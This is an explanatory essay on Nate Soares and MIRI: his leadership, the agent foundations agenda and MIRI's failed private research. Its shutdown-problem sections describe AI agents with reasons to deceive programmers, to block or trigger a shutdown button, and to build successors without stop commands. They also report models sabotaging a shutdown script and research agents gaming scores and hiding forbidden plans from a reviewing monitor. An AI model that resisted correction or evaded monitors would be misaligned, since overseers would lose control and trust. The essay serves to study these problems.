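# Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: his research, his leadership and his case against superintelligence

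## Who Nate Soares is and what he has led

Nate Soares is an American researcher in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and he ran it from June 2015 until 2023. Under him MIRI pursued a mathematical research agenda that he had largely written. It then pursued a second programme, which it kept mostly private, and in 2020 he reported that this programme had largely failed. He now argues that the world must stop developing superhuman AI altogether. He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made that case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

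MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its original purpose was to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky then came to worry that the AI he hoped for might be dangerous, and by the mid-2000s the institute was working on that danger, which AI scientists largely ignored at the time. It took its present name in January 2013, the year Soares first attended one of its workshops.

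Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives two examples: solving hard problems in theoretical physics and handling social situations deftly. In *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, Fallenstein and Soares take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

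Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. (MIRI's older writings use the term "Friendly AI".) It is a separate problem from making the AI capable. Soares gave an example of the difference in 2015, when he told an online audience that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued the goal of producing as much diamond as possible. Nobody disputes what diamond is, and the goal involves no moral question, so the difficulty he described lies in making a program pursue it.

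### From Google to the head of the institute

Soares took a degree in computer science and economics, and by 2013 he was a software engineer at Google. He cared less about AI than about designing better systems of government, which he had worked on in his spare time for years because he believed societies coordinate so badly that their worst problems go neglected. He explains how he changed course in *On saving the world*, an essay he wrote while still at Google. While researching a website of his own, he kept coming across Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. Through them he learned about the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI good enough at designing AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next.

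He already believed that little can hold back a strong enough intelligence. He had also vaguely assumed that a clever machine would discover good values, but he quickly dropped this assumption because he did not believe there were objective values to discover. He then spent months rechecking the argument, aware that learning of the danger from Yudkowsky had biased him towards Yudkowsky's view of it. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. Two of the beliefs that led him to agree, about how badly societies coordinate and how much intelligence can achieve, predated his thinking about AI risk.

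Soares worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for a workshop in December 2013, and a job offer followed soon after. MIRI (2014) announced its new team members on 13 March. In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) counted a dozen papers from his first year as a research fellow, half of them with himself as primary author. Six of the dozen belonged to the technical agenda, which MIRI compiled for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, hosted the conference. The meeting led to an open letter on AI, and the letter's research priorities document cited MIRI's agenda extensively.

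Soares also wrote for a general audience, under the name So8res on LessWrong and on his own blog, Minding Our Way. The blog's best-known theme is how to act on problems too large to feel. In *On caring*, he argues that human sympathy does not grow with the numbers, so a person who waits to feel a billion times more concern for a billion people will wait forever. He suggests multiplying instead. Someone who would give three minutes or three dollars to clean one oiled seabird, and learns that a spill has oiled thousands, can calculate that by his own valuation the birds are worth months of work. He then notices how many larger problems compete for the same months. A long series on the blog argues that guilt is a poor motive for such work and that people do better to act from what they already care about.

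In May 2015 MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) reported that he and the rest of the board had backed Soares unanimously, and praised his technical ability, clarity and grasp of strategy. Soares, a researcher who had been at MIRI for a little over a year, took over on 1 June. He had led student and volunteer groups and co-founded "a startup or two", but by his own account this was his first professional leadership role.

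Ten days into the job, Soares spent an afternoon answering questions on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money and effort do the most good. He then had three researchers, and a fourth was due in August. He wanted a larger team and closer ties with academic computer science, and he said that MIRI was more constrained by talent than by money. He expected to do much less mathematics himself and to think more about global coordination. Asked what work on existential risk was most neglected, he named policy and international coordination, because an aligned AI is much harder to build during an arms race.

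Soares saw only two routes to a good outcome. Either someone builds an aligned AGI powerful enough to prevent others from setting off an unsafe intelligence explosion, or countries coordinate closely enough to go slowly. Both looked hard to him, but he thought the first slightly more promising, and most of MIRI's work over the next several years followed from that judgment.

One questioner suggested that MIRI's results might help other people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares agreed. For instance, a good theory of how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet had time to compute would probably bring AGI closer. He defended the research by arguing that the world was heading for a bad outcome almost regardless, so the work mostly made losses come sooner while creating some wins that would otherwise not exist. He would rather have ten years and solid foundations than twenty years and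 systems made of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that the default outcome is nearly always disaster. If so, there is little to lose by hurrying. A reader who thinks the default is fairly safe, or merely unknown, should find the trade much worse, because losing a decade would then matter. His position is also in tension with itself, because his second route, coordination, needs time above all, and the research he was defending would use some of it up.

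### Who decided what

In about 2016 Soares, as MIRI's executive director, made Malo Bourgon chief operating officer. Bourgon had joined MIRI in 2012, just after a master's degree in engineering, and worked as a program management analyst. In the announcement on MIRI's blog, Soares called him the institute's "second-in-command" and gave him responsibility for the operations staff, events, finances and internal systems, along with some of the strategy and outreach. Soares kept research and the larger strategic questions. According to MIRI's *Our Team* page, Soares is the primary author of most of the agent foundations agenda, the institute's mathematical work on what it would mean for an AI to reason and choose reliably.

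Yudkowsky was a senior research fellow and board member, and was never chief executive during Soares's tenure, but his opinion counted for far more than those titles imply. Duleba (2023), in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*, wrote of the "de facto reality" that Yudkowsky's views carry great weight in the institute's direction. This matters when assessing Soares's record, because he answered for MIRI's decisions between 2015 and 2023 but seldom made the big ones alone. When Soares reported in 2020 that the private research had largely failed, he judged it by whether he or Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it.

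### The 2023 handover

MIRI tried a new arrangement in February 2023, made it official in June and announced it publicly in October. Gretta Duleba, its new communications manager, acknowledged in the announcement that the news was somewhat overdue. By then, the institute had made public communication its top priority, ahead of technical research.

Bourgon became chief executive officer. Soares moved to the new post of president, kept his seat on the board and continued to play a central part in setting vision and strategy. Yudkowsky replaced Edwin Evans as chair of the board, and Evans stayed on as a member. Alex Vermeer took over Bourgon's old job as chief operating officer, and Jimmy Rintjema became chief financial officer. The title changed from "Executive Director" to "CEO" because MIRI reserves the word "director" for board members, and Bourgon was not on the board.

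Duleba also disclosed that Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising. The board left the disagreement unresolved and gave each of them a separate budget for the work he favoured, on top of what the institute funded as a whole. This was a reasonable hedge. It was also a change from 2015, when MIRI had one agenda and its director mainly wanted to hire more people to work on it.

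Soares described the handover as "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", because Bourgon had run the institute from day to day for years. He said that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths. That had changed somewhat over the past year or so, as wider awareness of AI had opened "new social and political possibilities". He thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to take advantage of them.

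A member of staff gave some evidence for that last claim in the discussion under Duleba's announcement, writing that seven months of media appearances and polling had shown the public to be far more receptive than MIRI expected. The institute had grown used to its arguments failing to persuade people in the technology industry and had generalized too much from that. For a long time, the prevailing view inside MIRI had been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people into building it faster.

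A reader of Soares's statement asked why the status quo was being made permanent if morale was low. In a frank public reply, Bourgon wrote that staff were on average pessimistic about humanity's chances and had grown more so. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they once favoured most and had found nothing to replace them. Both men, he wrote, "very much wear their despair on their sleeve", which had been rough for the organisation because one was its chief executive and the other its founder.

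Bourgon answered that he had taken on more and more of a chief executive's duties over about seven years, which was the status quo Soares meant. But Soares had still been in charge, and so had shaped the institute's culture and how it described itself. Bourgon thought he was better than Soares at some parts of managing people, and he hoped to rally the staff in a way Soares had not.

The reader was not satisfied, and argued that leaders who display hopelessness damage an organisation whether or not the hopelessness is accurate. Another commenter defended the bluntness, saying that optimists had kept failing to take in the arguments until some people decided to be extremely clear. They could both be right, because plain speech about bad odds may be what an outside audience needs and still wear down the people who hear it at work every day. How much damage it did at MIRI is hard to say. The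 only testimony comes from insiders, and the despair arrived together with the failure of the research, which would have lowered spirits under any manager. Still, Bourgon had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since he was about to spend years working alongside both men.

MIRI's *Team* page still lists Bourgon as chief executive, Soares as president and Yudkowsky as co-founder. Soares and Yudkowsky are on the five-member board. Evans is still a director, and the page doesn't list a chair.

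*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), published on 27 October 2026, again identified Soares as MIRI's president. By then his work was largely public argument. He had recently told the podcast host Nicholas Thompson that he saw a more than 50% chance that humanity would not have another decade, though he did not regard this as inevitable. People inside the AI companies also come to him for advice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, contacted him a day or two before resigning in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. Soares suggested that he consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting. Coxon quit anyway, and his warning brought Soares's arguments a wider audience. Soares told Thompson he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him.

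## The agent foundations agenda and the shutdown problem

When Soares took charge of MIRI in 2015, the institute already had a research plan, which he had written with his colleague Benya Fallenstein. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out three aims. The first was highly reliable agent designs, meaning ways to build an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) that reliably pursues whatever goals people give it. The second was value specification, or how to specify goals that are actually good. The third was error tolerance, which meant making sure the agent helps people fix the mistakes that early versions will contain.

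Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to argue for doing theory first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the full tree, but Shannon's idea makes it clear what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar idea for general intelligence, and Soares later called this kind of work deconfusion. They thought testing alone would not be enough, since a superhuman system will find strategies that its makers never imagined. They cited an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby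 computers.

They chose problems that met four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning someone could make progress at once, without a working design for a superhuman AI. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they thought crucial but which plenty of people were already working on. It had to be focused, so that a solution would help with aligned systems in particular. And it had to be unsafe to delegate to machines. People could trust a capable AI to improve its own eyesight, since almost any goal gives it a reason to see better, but an AI with reasons to deceive its makers is a poor choice for removing those reasons.

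The agenda is weakest on focus. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that a good theory of reasoning or choice might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind, but replied that it would make aligned ones "markedly easier" to build. They offered no way to measure that, and Soares admitted in 2015 that some of this work would probably bring AGI closer, which weakens their reply.

They had more warnings than results on value specification. An AI that learns from examples labelled "good" (happy people) and "bad" (suffering people) may settle on the simplest pattern that fits, and fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. It is also not enough for the AI to work out what its makers meant, because it may not act on that knowledge, just as people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway.

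### Reasoning about mathematics, copies and successors

Most of the problems they thought tractable were about designing reliable agents. Many of these problems arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. It has limited time to think, other agents may run the same program, and it may build agents smarter than itself.

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. If a complicated machine in a box drops a ball down one of two chutes, the theory can describe someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but not someone who knows the machine exactly and has not had time to work out where the ball will go. Describing the second person requires a theory of logical uncertainty, and MIRI's 2016 paper "Logical Induction", with Scott Garrabrant as lead author and Soares as one of four co-authors, went a long way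 towards supplying one. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The prices are good if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. "Logical Induction" proves that a computer program can set such prices, and that the prices settle down, become consistent in the limit and come to reflect mathematical patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. The program is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, so its value is as a description of what good reasoning of this kind would be.

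The agenda's puzzle about choice is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Now suppose the players are copies of one deterministic program. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the other player's move as fixed and defects, although the two copies cannot choose differently. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to reason properly about what else would change if a program's output changed, including when the other player matches it only 98% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares answered in 2017 with functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it, so the two copies cooperate. But the theory needs an account of what would be true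 if a fixed mathematical function gave a different answer, and they had no general one. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that the theory can require an agent to take a box it can see contains a bomb, to save $100, because a nearly perfect predictor would almost always have left the box empty for an agent disposed to take it. Defenders accept this implication, but reply that agents with that disposition will almost never find a bomb in the box.

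An AI that builds a smarter successor faces a further difficulty, because it cannot check in advance everything the successor would do. If it could, the successor would not be smarter. The AI therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The natural argument is that the AI's own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Results going back to Gödel show that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot argue this way about itself without contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein had only partial solutions.

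### The shutdown problem

The agenda's best-known problem comes under error tolerance. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. A corrigible agent also must not deceive its programmers, should repair or report broken safety measures, and must build only corrigible agents.

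Soares and colleagues modelled the agent as maximizing the expected value of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For almost any utility function, the agent scores higher if it keeps running and keeps pursuing that function. So it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting its goals, even when it understands that they meant to give it different ones. Penalties for deception don't remove that reason, and they push the agent to look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

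To study this in miniature, they gave the agent a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. U_N is the programmers' first, possibly flawed attempt at writing down their goals. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one utility function U that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down if the programmers press the button.
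2. It has no reason to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The obvious approach is to score the agent by U_N until somebody presses the button and by U_S afterward, with a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its ordinary work and sees a 50% chance that the programmers will press. If shutdown is worth 2 points, its expected score is 6. The agent will lie if doing so loses it 1 point of work but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, because its expected score rises to 8.3. If shutdown is worth 20 points, behaving normally yields 15. The agent will then alarm the programmers if doing so loses it 1 point of work but raises the chance of a press to 90%, because that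 yields 18.9. Soares and colleagues proved that, for manipulations of this kind, a low enough shutdown reward gives the agent an incentive to block the button, and a high enough one gives it an incentive to bring about a press.

A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes both temptations in this example. But an agent's prospects change. One that wins the lottery now has more to lose from shutdown, and one that suffers a setback would do better to get its button pressed. The reward has to move with the agent's expectations, and the paper's fourth author, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a technique for this called utility indifference. In the version the paper analyses, with a for the agent's first action and E for an expected value:

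U = U_N if the button is not pressed

U = U_S + f(a) if the button is pressed

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The term f(a) is the utility the agent would have expected from its ordinary work minus the utility it expects from shutting down. After a press, the expected value of U is E[U_S | pressed; a] + f(a), which equals E[U_N | not pressed; a], the expected value of U without a press. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the probability of a press and will not give up any U_N to do so. Because f(a) does not depend on the agent's second action, an agent that sees the button pressed does what U_S rewards and shuts down.

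The repair fails in two ways. First, the agent won't give up any utility to keep its successors stoppable. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction machinery, where including a working stop command would lower U_N by 0.01 points and machinery that ignores the button would lower U_S by 1,000 points after a press. The agent leaves the command out to gain the 0.01, because the adjustment term subtracts a correspondingly lower expectation and so offsets the 1,000-point loss in full. It would do the same for any gain in U_N, however small, and any loss in U_S, however large, so condition 4 fails completely.

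The agent also "manages the news". Suppose U_N gives it 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; a] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't change the odds of tails, but the agent reasons as though pressing the button in bad cases prevented them. In a richer setting, an agent like this might gamble wildly, or commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment so that people shut it down.

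### Repairs and replies

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. The problem arises because the agent calculates what to expect given that nobody pressed the button, which is also evidence about the coin. It could instead calculate what would happen if something held the button up no matter how the coin landed. The coin would then land tails half the time with or without the arm, so both options would be worth 5 and the agent would gain nothing from the arm.

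A LessWrong user rediscovered a similar repair in a comment on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post that reprints part of the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book. In his version, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and earns £1 for every minute he has left before midnight. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, his reward rises by £10, so the change costs him nothing and he has no reason to interfere with the button. The commenter thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching an agent's goal, and wondered why the supplement treats the problem as open.

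In his own example, Bob will not spend one extra second on a route that passes near both places, because he knows he will be compensated. For the same reason, the construction agent spends nothing on stop commands. Soares and colleagues considered this failure the harder one to fix because compensation is central to the method. Conditions 4 and 5 also conflict, because an agent that maximizes U_N until someone presses the button cannot also give up some U_N to stay stoppable. Telling the agent to put staying stoppable above everything else would not work either, because it would use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

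The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, showed that the difficulty extends well beyond these particular formulas. He proved three theorems about agents that meet some ordinary-looking conditions on their preferences:

- An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause one.
- An agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have such a preference. Suppose it ranks short lives by whether it discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts, and long lives in the same way. Of the 36 pairs of a short life with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six.
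- The more patient the agent, the more it will pay to control the button. One that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow.

The theorems narrow the search, because an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must break at least one of their conditions. Thornley found no condition that an agent could clearly break to achieve this while staying useful. He has pursued breaking completeness, the condition that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Without completeness, an agent can have preferences among lives of the same length but none between a shorter life and a longer one, even if one of them improves slightly. Commenters on the LessWrong post raised two difficulties. Such an agent still needs a rule for choosing when it has no preference, and only some rules keep it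 stoppable. A very capable agent might also rewrite itself to fill the gaps in its preferences, because they can leave it open to exploitation.

Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, which removes the conflict with U_N because there is no separate U_N to protect. One commenter believed this had turned corrigibility into an engineering problem. Harms is less optimistic. He thinks that building corrigible agents is hard even for careful developers in no hurry, and that the world should stop capabilities research until the science catches up.

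In the supplement that *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints, Soares and Yudkowsky describe workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, at which nobody had a really good idea. They argue that corrigibility is "anti-natural", because the same thinking that gets an AI round a technical obstacle will also get it round a programmer's safeguard. According to the post, an earlier draft gave the intuitions they gained from this work as the real reason they were so confident that alignment is hard. A decade of failed repairs is thin evidence for that much confidence. They concede that the world has put far less effort into the shutdown problem than into string theory, and a few workshops without a solution are weak evidence that none exists.

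Several commenters went further and rejected the model. The 2015 paper covers only agents that maximize expected utility, which animals, people and today's language models routinely fail to do. Defenders replied that it is the best theory of rational agents available. One critic answered that a lack of rivals does not make a theory with a poor record informative. The critics are right about present systems. It is harder to say whether a much more capable AI would come to resemble a utility maximizer, but Soares's argument requires only that such an AI protect its goals in roughly the way a utility maximizer would.

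Experiments on real models have not settled the question. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of AI models, described follow-up work in which the resistance fell to zero once the prompt stated that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, which looks like confusion about instructions. A Palisade staff member replied that some models still resisted after many explicit instructions about priorities. Resistance also became more common when those instructions were moved from the user's message to the developer's, which ought to carry more authority, and ordinary confusion does not easily explain that. Still, behaviour that varies this much with wording is very unlike the steady calculation in the 2015 model.

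### Outside judgments

Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, reviewed the agenda twice. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research. Its technical advisers doubted that the agenda would do much to reduce risk, and Open Philanthropy compared the papers they had examined to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years. It still had reservations, but a well-regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of the logical induction paper. That review, the most favourable outside assessment, was of purely theoretical work and did not settle whether such work would make any actual AI safer.

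In the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky recall that grantmakers and journal editors struggled to see what the shutdown problem was, and that many people took the simple puzzles to mean that MIRI expected AI to be simple and mathematical. They argue that a difficulty that appears even in a toy model will probably not vanish in a messier world. That is often true, but a toy model can also create difficulties of its own, and critics say that the assumption of a perfect utility maximizer does this. The problem did find an academic audience. Thornley lists a dozen papers on it, starting with the one by Soares and his co-authors, and *Philosophical Studies* accepted Thornley's own paper.

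### Delegating the work to machines

When Soares and Fallenstein argued that some alignment problems are unsafe to delegate to machines, no machine could have attempted them, but now machines can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and compared results for up to 48 hours. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen.

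Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A smaller experiment is more relevant to the old worry about delegation. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

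The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning the same model hoping for a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed proposals. None of the disguised plans reached the top three, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. This is a mild case of what Soares and Fallenstein feared, and the safeguards worked because an automatic test could score every method. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they could be scored this way, and they caution that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

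It is much harder to score how well models judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost every model's score was statistically hard to distinguish from chance, and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance. The margins of error are about plus or minus ten percentage points, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the human raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Even so, models that rank among the best at long practical tasks showed little sign of sharing experts' judgment about research proposals.

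Soares and Fallenstein expected early superhuman systems to take over much of alignment research, provided people could trust the results. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes to build that trust in stages, with automated researchers doing much of the experimental work on better ways to check AI systems, including for scheming, where an AI hides its real aims. The plan is weakest when the automated researcher is itself scheming, which is the case Soares and Fallenstein had in mind. Their own field would still be awkward to hand over to AI. A computer can check a proof that utility indifference makes an agent careless about its successors, whoever wrote the proof, but no comparable test can confirm that the five conditions for a shutdown button are the right ones. An AI that wanted to mislead its makers could therefore propose a sixth condition.

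## Private research, its failure and the pessimism that followed

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private. Soares (2018) defended both decisions in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post he signed and other staff helped to write. His defence depends on deconfusion, which he described as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

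One of his examples is infinity. At ten, he could not see how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was still no match for Georg Cantor, but he could think clearly about infinity because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. Another example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered much about it by intuition, but could pass that intuition on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and condensed it into a few equations that other physicists could use.

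Soares thought alignment was still at Faraday's stage. He had to take care to avoid talking nonsense when he explained what he meant by "optimization" or by "aiming" an AI at a task. For instance, he believed that some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world, which a chess program does not do. But he could not say why a hunter-gatherer's thoughts about a forest full of spirits are about the real world while a chess program's reasoning about the board is not.

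His examples show that clearing up a confusion can transform a field. They are much less informative about how long that takes, which mattered because MIRI believed it was working to a deadline. He chose cases in which somebody succeeded, and people had puzzled over infinity for some two thousand years before Cantor.

### What MIRI said about the new research

In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), the institute said only that it was starting to explore new directions while continuing with agent foundations. Soares's post a year later described the themes of the new research but not its technical content. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier.

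In its most ambitious line of research, MIRI sought a replacement for gradient descent, the method used to train today's AI models, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Gradient descent works on a huge range of problems, but even the makers of the resulting systems struggle to understand how they work. MIRI wanted an equally general method that people could understand and direct from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use. MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and it built software to experiment on alignment problems that nobody had yet expressed in code.

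Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about what kind of data each part of a program may handle. Soares said this gave researchers clear feedback, because the code either passed its checks or failed. The work also meant that MIRI could use good engineers, whereas previously only an unusual type of mathematician had been able to speed up its research. MIRI told engineers they needed neither a doctorate nor experience in machine learning.

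Soares admitted that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work, and that the new methods would not sort pictures of cats any time soon. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the post on LessWrong, where Charlie Steiner raised a harder problem in a comment. He argued that any model that can recognise cats will be very complicated, and doubted that building it from different parts would change that. If he is right, a replacement for gradient descent could be transparent in principle and still produce systems too complicated for people to understand. Soares did not say how MIRI hoped to avoid this.

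### The argument for secrecy

Under the nondisclosed-by-default policy, MIRI would keep most results private unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Soares first argued that the policy would let MIRI work faster, because writing papers takes time. He also thought early results were of little use to anyone else. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, for example, and he valued it mainly because it made its subject less confusing. Readers so often misunderstood the purpose of MIRI's papers that he doubted they were gaining much from them.

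He still worried, as he had in 2015, that MIRI's theories might help people build powerful AI, and he used two pieces of mathematics to explain why this is hard to predict. Computers round numbers off, so small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through every step, which guarantees that the true answer lies between them. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it doesn't help anyone racing to build AI. If alignment insights are like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can.

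Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot recognise a cat by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. An alignment insight might open up new kinds of AI in the same indirect way, perhaps five or ten years later. Since nobody can tell in advance which sort of insight they have, Soares favoured long delays before release.

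This worry hindered research even before anyone published anything. Researchers, Soares included, reported that they shied away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They said they could think more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions secret. The secrecy meant they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

Soares expected the policy of keeping research private to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and judge new researchers. Outsiders would be less able to build on its work or correct it, and donors would have less evidence to go on. Collaboration with people working on the same problems would suffer, and keeping secrets would take effort. He thought these drawbacks would be substantial, but that the policy would still speed up the research considerably.

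Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group of its kind to stop publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences.

Readers on LessWrong raised drawbacks that Soares had not addressed. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers and were learning the field by reading MIRI's work. He added that rough notes would serve them nearly as well as finished papers. A doctoral student who planned to write about corrigibility and related problems thought the policy might be right, but feared spending a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Others were more supportive. David Manheim saw a parallel in biosecurity, where public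 discussion of how to prevent an attack can give attackers ideas, and agreed that having to separate what one thinks from what one says is a burden.

Soares had invited outside researchers who shared MIRI's interests to get in touch or apply for a job. This helped established researchers somewhat but did very little for Hobson's beginners. The fear of speeding up AI was reasonable in 2018. Soares noted, though, that it mattered less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have no time to influence it. Deep learning has produced today's most capable systems without MIRI's private ideas, so the secrecy probably prevented little harm.

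### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress on the new research but disappointment with its concrete results. In a December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) published a statement from Soares that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year across the whole institute, including its other research and the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It did not say how much went to the failed project.

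Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI had managed the project badly, a better team might try the same idea. If the problem was too hard, it might need far more people or time. A flaw in the theory would be the most damaging, because the project drew on the same ideas as the agent foundations agenda. Soares still had some hope for the theory. A few of the staff kept trying to rescue the work, while others left or moved to different projects.

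An outsider has no way to choose between these explanations. A failed experiment normally warns other people off a dead end, but only if they know what was tried. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, in some areas of research, hardly anyone outside MIRI knows what it tried or how it went. Secrecy may also have made the failure harder for MIRI itself to diagnose, because outside criticism is one of the usual ways to find out that a theory is wrong. The speed-up Soares predicted was not enough to save the project, though there is no evidence that openness would have saved it.

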